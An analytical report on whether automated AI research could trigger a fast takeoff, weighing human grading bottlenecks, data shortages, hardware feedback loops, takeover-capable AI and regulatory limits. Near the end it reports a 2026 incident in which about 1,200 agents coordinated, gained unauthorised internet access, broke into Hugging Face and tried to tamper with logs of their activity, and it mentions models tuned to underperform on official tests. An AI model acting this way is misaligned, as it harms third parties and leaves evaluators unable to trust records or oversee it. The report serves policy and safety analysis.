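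Other measures at Anthropic have the same weakness. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower.

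Anthropic is already short of human judgement for reviewing code. By the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human review had become a bottleneck. Claude now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. In a test on old code, this reviewer found about a third of the bugs that had caused past failures of Anthropic's chatbot. It adds to what human reviewers catch, but it can't safely replace them while it misses about two thirds of such bugs.

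### Judging ideas before testing them

A human researcher's most valuable skill may be knowing which ideas to try. AI systems that lack this skill may waste scarce compute on poor experiments, even if they write code very quickly.

Anthropic tested whether Claude models could suggest better next steps than its researchers, using real sessions in which the researchers had worked with Claude. The company found 129 moments where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed the models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's suggestion was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

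These figures favour the models, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly. In another 127 cases where the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's suggestions about 42% of the time. Nobody tried the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess where they would have led. The improvement from one model to the next is better evidence than any single score.

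Models can also predict whether whole research ideas will work, and Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems sometimes did this better than human experts. Training on past research results can improve these predictions without human grades, but the supply of new examples depends on how much compute is available for experiments. Wen and colleagues worked with small models that took less than two hours to fine-tune. A company could test many ideas on models like these in a day, but it couldn't do this with ideas that need a three-month training run.

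Interconnects doubts that practice of this kind will produce great researchers. It describes AI research as a messy process in which people look through data, build intuitions and sometimes gamble on large experiments. For example, the team behind the Tülu 3 model found that a small set of examples about following instructions also improved the model's mathematics, which Interconnects calls a lucky find. An agent that tried only to raise a mathematics score might never have tried those examples, although one with enough computing power could find such effects by testing many unlikely combinations.

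A reader who expects a rapid software-only explosion replied that the forecasts with the largest speed-ups assume AI systems that can outperform people at the whole job of research, including the messy parts. According to this reader, *AI 2027* estimates that getting from superhuman programmers to superhuman AI researchers would take about five years at the ordinary human pace, though it expects AI assistance to shorten that time.

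Anthropic argues that brilliant judgement may matter less than people think, because ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This supports the case for a large speed-up even if AI systems never choose problems well. It doesn't show that progress could keep accelerating, because people would still have to make those choices.

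### Where people are still needed

In the experiments so far, AI systems have needed little human grading to write code, run experiments or improve a fixed score. People have been needed mainly to choose the problems, design scores that are hard to exploit and decide which results to trust. Choosing the next step within a project has still needed some human judgment, but models are getting better at it.

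People need time to build a test, but they can use the same test to grade many attempts. Suppose a team needs four weeks to create a good test and agents need five days to exhaust it. Each round takes 33 days, and making the agents ten times as fast would shorten it only to 28.5 days. But the company could have 50 teams building tests for different problems, and some tests would remain useful for much longer than five days. The delay would therefore limit each line of research more than it limited the company's total progress.

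AI systems might eventually choose the problems too. A company could reward an agent's choice of research question according to how much the answer improved the next model. But if each new model takes three months to train, the company would get only four results a year, and each would reflect thousands of decisions. Tests on small models would give results much sooner, but someone would have to judge whether they were likely to hold for large models.

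## From faster AI research to general ability

An AI system that excels at AI research may still be bad at running a restaurant or negotiating a contract. Programs can grade much of AI research, and the experiments run on machines the AI company already owns, but most other work has neither advantage. Automated research could therefore accelerate while broad ability lags behind, because improving broad ability requires waiting for people and markets to react to what AI systems do. Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that efficiency could rise sharply without general ability, so measures of efficiency can't settle whether this would happen.

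Reed's essay *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) argues that broad ability will arrive only through slow and expensive use of AI in the real world. By contrast, in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, a September 2026 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson accepts that data shortages will cause delays but expects them to be fairly short.

### Practice needs problems

Reed assumes that AI systems become good at what they practise. He points out that models could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but were still far from able to practise law, and could still lose at tic-tac-toe. He thinks such gaps mostly reflect what the training data covered, so he sees no reason for automated AI research to close them. Developers also seem to add skills one at a time. Mechanize, which builds training environments, describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to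 fix a single failure in a leading model.

This premise is too strong if it means that training on one task never improves performance on another. The small model that Yin and colleagues trained only on mathematics also became much better at conversation. But training directly on conversation helped far more, which fits Reed's view.

Reed's next premise is that companies lack the data AI models need to practise most kinds of work. Code is an exception because the text programmers produce is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains advice and commentary but few records of people doing the work step by step. Reed compares training on this material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

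Reed suggests imagining how good models would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that progress would have required tens of billions of hours of human labour. At the 36,000 hours a day that Mercor's experts work, ten billion hours would take about 760 years. He believes most work today is in the position programming would be in without the internet.

Today's models have much lower sample efficiency than people, meaning that they learn much less from each example. Better algorithms could reduce the amount of data they need, but Reed argues that no gain in sample efficiency helps when there are no examples. He doubts, for instance, that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort. He accepts that AI could speed up drone design, but doubts that it could do the whole job without advice from the front line or seeing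 its first prototypes crash.

But people also start new jobs without records of those jobs and learn from their first attempts. An AI system that learned as quickly could do the same, so the lack of existing data matters less than how many real attempts the system would need.

### What a simulation leaves out

Simulated practice might replace those attempts. Reed objects that an AI company would have trouble telling whether the practice had worked. If it built an automated test of the ability to win elections, a model could score higher every month without getting better at winning real votes. Reed calls the result a "Goodhart Singularity", in which an isolated system appears to approach superintelligence but only improves its test scores. He cites evidence from SWE-bench, where project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

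He adds a more speculative argument, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, though he notes that Ludwig von Mises made it earlier. People reveal what they want by what they buy, and some of that information doesn't exist until someone offers them a choice. A simulator can't contain data on how customers responded to a product that nobody has sold. Reed has a similar experience with the board game *Twilight Imperium*, which takes about 12 hours to play. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but it is useless within minutes because the other players don't do what he expected.

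AlphaGo Zero learned to win at Go through self-play, without studying human opponents. But a strong move in Go is strong against any opponent, whereas the best move in a game of alliances or a market depends on what other people want.

This is a good reason to think that AI systems will need some contact with real customers, but it gives little indication of how much. A company could offer a new product to a thousand people and learn from their reactions within days, but it would need much longer to find out whether a new restaurant can survive.

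Reed acknowledges that AI companies can be their own customers for programming and for some marketing, communications and legal work. They could also build factories and record the workers, but he expects this to be slow and very expensive. A reader of his essay replied that generalisation sometimes improves suddenly, an effect called grokking, and that industries where AI is easy to deploy could supply enough data cheaply. Nobody knows how much data such an improvement would require.

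The essay argues that AI research could accelerate without producing equally fast gains in medicine or management. Even if every premise is correct, this doesn't rule out a software-only singularity. Reed made a stronger claim in an interview for Transformer's July 2026 article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. He said that AI research itself involves many skills that take real-world experience, such as running huge computing clusters and coordinating dozens of projects, and that a lack of data would slow the intelligence explosion from the start.

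### A better learner instead of more data

Davidson agrees that today's algorithms would need far too much data to automate the whole economy. A language model trains on roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. But he expects automated researchers to discover much more efficient ways to learn, and other AI systems to use these methods to master ordinary jobs.

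Davidson's argument depends on the difference between a trained network and the learning algorithm that produced it. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, because its weights encode knowledge of chess, but the AlphaZero algorithm can produce a strong player of either game. Similarly, engineers developed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Davidson therefore thinks people who point to the poor generalisation of trained networks should look at how general the learning algorithms are instead.

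He sees several routes to a more efficient learner:

- Better algorithms for training a model from scratch.
- Better in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from material in front of it without any change to its weights.
- Synthetic data, which a model writes after seeing a small amount of real data.
- Entirely new approaches, which automated researchers could look for in parallel.

In-context learning already needs far fewer examples than training from scratch, but it is less flexible than human learning and works over shorter periods. Davidson expects fixing this would require models to store and reuse internal "thoughts" instead of only words.

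Reed's argument has limited historical support. He says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language model training has improved, and he cites Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute much of the measured progress in training efficiency to better data. If they are right, past software progress is weak evidence that a much more sample-efficient algorithm is close.

People show that efficient learning is possible. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, according to Transformer, while Waymo's cars needed many orders of magnitude more. But the 20 hours leave out the 16 years the teenager has already spent learning how objects move and how other people behave, and the much longer period over which evolution shaped the human brain. The blogger Dynomight doubts that AI developers can simply copy whatever makes people so efficient.

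### Above the human-quality ceiling

Davidson's forecast begins at what he calls AI-human parity, the point at which a company would make about as much research progress using only its AI systems as using only its human researchers without modern AI. He concedes that data shortages could significantly delay parity, especially if skills from reinforcement learning keep carrying over poorly to other tasks. In that case, companies might have to build training data for most parts of AI research.

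Once research is largely automated, he expects a further slowdown at the human-quality ceiling, the level of the best training data that developers can easily obtain from human experts and the things people have built. Below the ceiling, a company can improve its data by removing bad examples, paying experts for demonstrations or asking models to recreate existing software. Above it, there is nobody better to copy, so an AI system has to work for a long time to produce an unusually good answer, and developers then train the next model to give answers that good more quickly. This takes computing power that the company could have used for experiments.

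Davidson doesn't think the ceiling is a hard limit. Experts can sometimes pose problems that no person can solve but whose solutions they can check. If a model solves one, the record of how it did so is better than any human demonstration. He also notes that training data has already approached the ceiling in many areas. If software progress hasn't slowed there, the ceiling's effect may be small.

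Davidson calls the other problem the paradigm tax. It arises when AI systems invent techniques that no human has written about. Today's models know how to use Transformers because they have read millions of tutorials, forum answers and pieces of code. If an AI system invents a replacement, there may be only a few papers about it, and a model that needs many examples will learn little from them. Davidson thinks AI systems could temporarily fall back below human parity after changing their own methods.

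A company could have AI systems write many varied examples of the new technique in use. This would take time and computing power, and models often learn less from text written by models than from text written by people. The company could also avoid techniques that are hard for its models to learn, but it would miss some of the best improvements. Davidson expects the tax to disappear once models learn efficiently. Thousands of copies could then practise a new technique at once, which no group of people could match.

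A reader of the essay on Forethought's newsletter questioned whether the explosion could get that far. Researchers need good taste about which ideas to pursue, and in a fast-moving field they must keep updating it from only a few examples. The reader therefore suspected that accelerating progress might be difficult or impossible until AI systems match human sample efficiency.

Davidson partly answers this in his footnotes. At parity, he expects people to keep doing the parts of research that provide little data, while AI systems working alone would have to compensate for the lack of data with constant checking and a lot more thinking. But research would then still have to wait for people. By the earlier calculations, even a 5% human share limits the pace to 20 times today's if nothing else can replace that work.

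### Does the handicap stay the same size?

Davidson mainly argues that losing human data would slow every step, but each step would still be faster than the last. He gives an example in which AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the data shortage makes each step 50% longer, they take six months and one and a half months, so progress still accelerates. Davidson would be surprised if data shortages made the whole explosion take more than twice as long.

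The arithmetic is correct for a handicap that stays the same size. In the 17-month example based on Chan and colleagues' figures, each doubling of the software level takes 76% as long as the one before. If every doubling takes 50% longer, the ratio between them doesn't change. If the handicap instead multiplies by g with each doubling, then

new ratio = 0.76 × g

Progress accelerates only if this is below 1, so g has to be less than about 1.32. A handicap that grows by about 32% per doubling cancels the acceleration. The table shows the effect over the nine doublings in the example. The growing handicaps add no delay to the first doubling, which takes 4.5 months.

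| Handicap | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 17 months |
| Fixed at 50% | 76% | 26 months |
| Grows 10% per doubling | 84% | 22 months |
| Grows 20% per doubling | 91% | 29 months |
| Grows 32% per doubling | 100% | 41 months |
| Grows 50% per doubling | 114% | 72 months |

Progress can therefore still accelerate somewhat while the handicap grows, and a slowly growing handicap may cause less delay at first than a large fixed one. If extra research effort helps less, slower growth in the handicap is enough to stop the acceleration. With λ at 0.6 and the same r, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and a handicap that grows by about 12% per doubling cancels that speedup.

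Davidson's fixed handicap describes research that has stopped using human data. Once people can no longer contribute, there is no more human input to lose, so the handicap doesn't grow from one step to the next. This reasoning doesn't apply to research that still has to wait for human grades.

If grading adds a month to every doubling, the first takes 22% longer and the ninth, which would otherwise have taken about two weeks, takes three times as long. The nine doublings take 26 months, the same as with the fixed 50% delay. After that the two cases diverge, because no doubling can take less than the month of grading.

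A shortage of grading hours can be worse. When grading is the scarce input and the number of hours is fixed, each doubling of the software level multiplies the handicap by

2^(λ(1 − η))

where η is label efficiency. With λ at 1.40 and η at 0.5, the handicap grows by about 62% per doubling, roughly twice what is needed to cancel the acceleration. If η is 0.9, it grows by only 10%. A learner with much better sample efficiency would probably also get more from each grade, so Davidson's proposed solution to the data shortage could raise η as well. Hiring more graders would help too.

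The handicap could also grow because better work is harder to judge. Interconnects argues that each further task is becoming more expensive for AI to solve. The usual equations already account for some of this through β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, so only the extra difficulty of obtaining good grades should count toward the handicap. Davidson's constant handicap is therefore more plausible for work that programs can grade, including much of AI research, than for work that people must judge.

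Davidson also considers a case where the ceiling has the opposite effect. If data gradually became harder to improve as it approached the human level, this growing difficulty would already have slowed past software progress. The difficulty would stop growing above the ceiling, so progress would accelerate more than past trends suggest. He thinks a single slowdown is more likely.

### Testing a learner without the real task

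Reed and Davidson disagree most clearly about whether an AI company could recognise a good learning algorithm without testing it on real work. Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell which of two algorithms was better at learning on the job without a varied set of real problems. Davidson thinks they could develop an algorithm on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones. If an algorithm developed on mathematics and programming also learned to play *World of Warcraft*, use specialist accounting software and navigate government IT systems, he would expect it to learn physical work too, and he thinks the company could check this with a small number of real tasks.

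Reed argues that evolution needed a diverse set of problems to produce human learning. Davidson replies, in effect, that people can learn string theory even though it wasn't one of those problems. Human history supports the idea that a learning algorithm can transfer to unfamiliar work, but it doesn't show that simulated problems are enough to produce such an algorithm, because human brains evolved in the real world.

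Researchers have tested smaller versions of the idea by having a computer discover rules for reinforcement learning. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes a rule that a program learned entirely from toy environments, which then had some success on Atari games. In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that such rules performed worse in unfamiliar environments, and that how well they transferred depended on the training environments. Their method automatically selected more useful training levels and, using only simple grid-worlds, produced a rule that did significantly better on Atari than the earlier approach.

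The strongest result comes from Google DeepMind, where Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to decide how agents should update themselves after each experience. They had many agents learn with this network in different environments and adjusted it to make the agents learn better. The first version was trained on 57 Atari games and also worked on two collections of games that were not in its training set. The researchers added those collections to the training set for a second version, then tested both versions on three further games. The learned update rules matched or beat leading human-designed ones on several benchmarks.

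This supports Davidson's claim that learning algorithms can transfer, and people didn't have to grade the agents' play. But Oh and colleagues also found that the rule improved with the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments, which is close to Reed's point that varied problems are needed. All of the environments were games with clear scores, so the experiment couldn't test whether the result extends to real work.

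Spreadsheets are a modest example of that step. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025) introduced TabPFN, a model that fills in a missing column of a table using the other columns. Older methods had been the best at this for 20 years. Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, trained TabPFN-2.5 only on artificial tables. But the company still used benchmarks to measure the model's performance, and it also offers a version with extra training on real data. Predicting a column is also much easier to check than deciding how to run a company.

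Choosing a learning algorithm may require much less real data than training a worker. Suppose one algorithm learns better than another in 70% of jobs. If a company tests both on 30 randomly chosen jobs, the better algorithm will win most of the comparisons about 98% of the time. The test would be quick for customer support, where problems and complaints appear within days, but slow for long-term strategy. It wouldn't help if the company misjudged the results or chose jobs unlike the rest.

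Reed is therefore right that the company needs some real problems, but his argument doesn't show that the company would need to deploy AI throughout the economy before finding a good algorithm. Davidson's plan needs only a modest set of real tests, as long as the results arrive soon enough to guide the research.

### From a good learner to a working economy

A better learning algorithm would still need examples of each job. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, they would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. For a role that only one person holds, AI would have to learn more slowly, by following that person around.

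Davidson worries more that companies will refuse to share their data. A firm that sells its records may help train an AI system that its competitors can use. In his example, three sandwich suppliers make $1 each. If all three sell their data, the industry makes $9. If only two sell, it makes $5, but the third supplier gets $4 of that because it controls the missing piece. Each firm therefore has a reason to refuse, even though all could gain by cooperating. Davidson expects many firms to accept a deal in which the AI company trains a private system for them and can't use their data elsewhere. Once one firm in a competitive industry accepts, its rivals will find it hard to refuse.

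He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion. That estimate depends on his earlier assumption that models will learn about as efficiently as people, and on companies being willing to adopt AI quickly.

Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, is less confident. He told Transformer that a shortage of human experts, such as top specialists in finding security flaws in AI systems, is a serious bottleneck. He also thinks recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods, and that companies that try to expand too quickly will "just produce slop". These are problems with today's methods, which Davidson expects automated researchers to replace.

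Self-driving cars suggest that even a promising algorithm can be slow to master a real-world task. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that driving took decades to automate because safety and practical limits slowed each round of learning. A car can't learn from crashes in traffic as freely as AlphaZero could learn from lost games of chess. Similar limits apply to surgery, but much less to bookkeeping.

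Reed expects similar delays in industry. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC recorded and narrated their work, he thinks that the company would need months of recordings before training could begin, and that the first attempt would fail. If each attempt required new recordings, Davidson's four months of recording would leave time for three attempts within his one-year estimate. Ten attempts would take more than three years.

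## Fast takeoff by routes other than software alone

A fast takeoff would be possible even if the sceptics are right that automated AI research on fixed hardware would slow down instead of accelerating. That slowdown would rule out a software-only singularity, but companies keep buying hardware, and progress can be very fast for a while without being self-sustaining.

### Dangerous AI before new chip factories

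In an essay on takeoff, Greenblatt and Mallen suggest asking whether a leading developer could build AI capable of taking over the world without first using AI to raise the production of computing hardware more than tenfold above its existing trend. This question is more directly about the outcome people worry about. They call an AI system takeover-capable if it would have more than a 25% chance of taking over, alone or with human allies, in a world where nobody else had powerful AI.

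The hardware condition matters because new chip factories take a long time to build and are hard to hide. If OpenAI sold its AI's labour to ASML, the Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, the world would see that AI was transforming industry. The wait for new factories would slow AI progress, and ASML and the Dutch government would gain some influence over what happened next.

A software-only singularity might not be enough to produce takeover-capable AI without this expansion. The acceleration could be too slow, or a rival that did expand chip production could overtake the developer. It also isn't necessary, because a developer might get there in several other ways:

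- Ordinary progress in software and hardware might bring large gains in ability at the critical point.
- The developer might buy far more of the chips that existing factories can make.
- Researchers might find a major new method, as they seem to have done with reasoning models in 2024.
- Automation might speed up research once, without starting a self-sustaining loop.
- Competitors might be so far behind that slower progress is enough.

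Greenblatt and Mallen think this outcome is about 75% likely to be feasible if AI that outperforms top human experts arrives before 2040, and about 60% likely to happen. They expect to revise these figures. One reader objected that hardware, software and spending have always grown together, and saw no reason for software to start growing faster than the others just as AI became dangerous. Another objected that today's AI might already meet their definition, since a country with sole access to powerful AI would have an enormous advantage. Greenblatt agreed that the definition is problematic.

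Not all of these routes involve a fast takeoff. AI may suddenly become dangerous while improving at its current pace, if it reaches a certain level of capability.

### More chips from existing factories

Greenblatt estimates that each year software has become three to four times as efficient and developers' hardware has grown about fourfold. Together these give a 12- to 16-fold gain per year, so a thousandfold gain would take two and a half to three years. Ordinary scaling is therefore too slow to produce a fast takeoff without automation.

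It may not need much. If AI systems do all the research and hardware grows at a steady rate n, the number of AI researchers rises with both software and hardware. When r is below 1, the growth rate of software then settles at

n r / (1 − r)

The world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to figures cited in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. If r is 0.9, software would eventually grow nine times as fast as the computing stock, doubling about every 24 days and improving a thousandfold in under eight months, even though an r of 0.9 is too low for a software-only singularity.

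Software would take about 11 months to get halfway from today's pace to that growth rate if λ is 1.40, or 26 months if λ is 0.6. But if full automation immediately made software progress ten times as fast, the pace would start above that rate and fall towards it. The result is also sensitive to r. If r is 0.5, software would settle at the same growth rate as hardware, which is slower than software's current pace.

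Hardware can't keep growing this quickly without new factories. When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, AI chips made up about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer. Using the rest for AI chips would increase their supply less than sevenfold. That could contribute to a fast takeoff, but software would still have to improve about 150-fold for a thousandfold gain overall.

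### Loops that include chips

AI can also help design better chips and build more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats these as two feedback loops alongside the software loop. All three involve delays, which are probably longest for chip production because it requires building factories and equipment.

The slower loops seem more likely to keep accelerating once they start. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. One reason may be that a company can double its output by copying an existing factory, whereas doubling software efficiency requires new ideas.

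80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback loops other than the one in algorithms may take five to 20 years instead of a few months. By themselves, these loops are unlikely to compress years of progress into months at first. They matter more in combination with software. If a software loop falls just short of the threshold, even a weak hardware loop could push it over.

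A simplified example with invented values shows how. Suppose AI systems do all software research and a share f of hardware research, and their number grows with the product of software efficiency and computing power. If the number of human researchers stays fixed and nothing else limits progress, growth accelerates when

r for software + f × (r for hardware) > 1

With returns of 0.8 for software and 4 for hardware, AI would have to do only a little over 5% of hardware research for the two feedback loops together to drive a fast takeoff, though neither would be strong enough alone. The hardware return of 4 is a little below the historical estimate for graphics processors.

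### A singularity within six years?

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies such combinations in a model of the whole economy. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years.

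Here a singularity means that output grows to infinity in finite time. The six years include a long period of slower growth. In the simplest equation with this property, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time remaining, so it would reach ten times its starting value about seven months before the singularity. A fast takeoff could come at the end of a process that had been visible for years.

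If every sector automated the same share of its tasks, the threshold for explosive growth would be 13%, and 8% would be enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards the threshold as automating one in the production of final goods.

These low thresholds depend on the favourable assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, which means that the tasks only people can do never cap growth. With a lower elasticity, growth would trail off, though Davidson and colleagues find that automating the remaining tasks fast enough can offset this. They also warn in their column that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity, and that physical limits on building computing hardware could slow it further. Trammell's doubts about parallel research also apply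 to growth models of this kind.

If people must grade research and nothing can replace their judgement, grading is the kind of bottleneck the six-year simulation leaves out. But a growing economy could pay for more grading. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes a loop in which higher output finances data collection as well as computing, which could relieve some bottlenecks.

### Grading on the slower routes

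Human grading would do little to slow progress that comes from buying more chips. Pretraining needs no grades, and a developer can get the usual improvement from a larger model with roughly its current grading methods. But if the larger model does work that people can't judge, the quality of their grades could limit what it learns after pretraining.

In chip development, measurements can replace much of the human judgement. Engineers can test whether a chip works, how fast it runs and how much power it uses, though these tests take time. Waiting for human grades would also add little to the longest delays. If a new factory takes two years, a month of human review would make that round about 4% longer, compared with a third longer for a three-month training round.

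Wider use of AI also produces feedback that no team of paid graders could match. If 100 million people each spent ten minutes a day reading, correcting or rejecting AI work, they would supply almost 17 million hours a day, over 450 times what Mercor's experts supply. A programmer who deletes an AI system's code gives a useful signal without filling in a form, and so does a customer who returns a product the system recommended.

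Much of this feedback would be poor. Users often can't tell whether legal advice is correct, and they may prefer an answer that flatters them. Real results are more informative, but having more users doesn't make them arrive sooner.

Wide use therefore solves a shortage of grades more easily than a delay in getting them. It could support a takeoff in which each generation learns from the deployment of the one before, at perhaps a few generations a year, but not weekly rounds if each round depended on results that take months. Wide use would also make the AI's abilities public, so a takeoff that relied on it would be harder to keep secret than one inside a company's data centres.

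### Human evaluation as a speed limit

A company might keep people in the loop because its AI systems need human grades to improve, or it might choose to go slowly when it could improve the systems faster without people. Removing the human step would stop the improvement in the first case and speed it up in the second.

Chan and colleagues propose several rules that could make such a choice compulsory. Governments could require independent evaluators to test AI systems before companies use them internally, or place evaluators inside the companies, as the American nuclear regulator places inspectors at power plants. They could also make further development conditional on safety measures or wider consultation, or limit how much capabilities increase in a given period.

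A compulsory evaluation wouldn't necessarily prevent a fast takeoff. Suppose each generation takes 13 weeks to train, and people then evaluate it for eight weeks before it can do any research. If each generation improves the software 32-fold, two generations improve it about a thousandfold in 42 weeks. The evaluation would lengthen each round without limiting how much the software improves in it, and companies would have an incentive to make each improvement larger.

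Limiting the increase in capability would address this directly. If regulators allowed effective compute to grow no more than tenfold a year, a thousandfold gain would take three years, about as long as it takes now by Forethought's count. The limit would prevent a fast takeoff by definition, as long as regulators could measure effective compute.

That would be difficult. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how a single measure of software progress should weigh gains in efficiency against gains in capability. A company could make its model a hundred times cheaper to run without changing its test scores, and so increase its AI workforce a hundredfold. A limit on test scores alone would not prevent this. Regulators would have to track the total amount of AI research as well as each system's ability, and a developer could still tune its models to score lower on the official tests.

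### Who could drop the limit?

If a model can't improve without human judgement, every developer faces that obstacle, whatever its rivals do. But a limit that people choose lasts only while everyone who could abandon it keeps to it, or while others can stop them from abandoning it.

Suppose two equally advanced companies accept the eight-week evaluation, and one secretly drops it. The careful company completes five generations in 105 weeks, while its rival completes eight. If each generation triples the efficiency of the software, the rival's software ends up 27 times as efficient as the careful company's. The careful company may have to choose between dropping the evaluation and falling behind, and each company may drop it early because it expects the other to.

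This outcome isn't inevitable. Evaluations can catch faults that would have delayed a company by more than eight weeks, and a company with a comfortable lead can wait without losing it. That is one reason Greenblatt and Mallen include weak competition among the routes to takeover-capable AI, but weak competition would also give the leader time for human review.

A law can stop a company from gaining by breaking the limit, at least within one country. The government that passed it can still repeal it, and may want to if it thinks a rival state is moving faster. Chan and colleagues therefore want policymakers to prepare ways of verifying compliance with possible domestic and international agreements. They also suggest closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, including the ability to pause particular workloads. But a government could use badly designed rules to slow every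 company except one it favours, and delay would also postpone benefits such as new medical treatments.

The AI systems themselves might get around the limit. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work separately on cybersecurity tests, coordinated over a makeshift message board. The agents gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their own activity. Human evaluators who relied on such records could approve a system without knowing what it had done.

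Deliberate limits on AI development would be easiest to enforce on the hardware route, because a developer that needs new factories depends on chipmakers, equipment suppliers and several governments, any of which could insist on an evaluation before continuing to help. A company improving software on machines it already owns depends much less on others. Limits would therefore be hardest to enforce on the software route, where progress could be fastest, unless governments already have access to the data centres when the acceleration begins.
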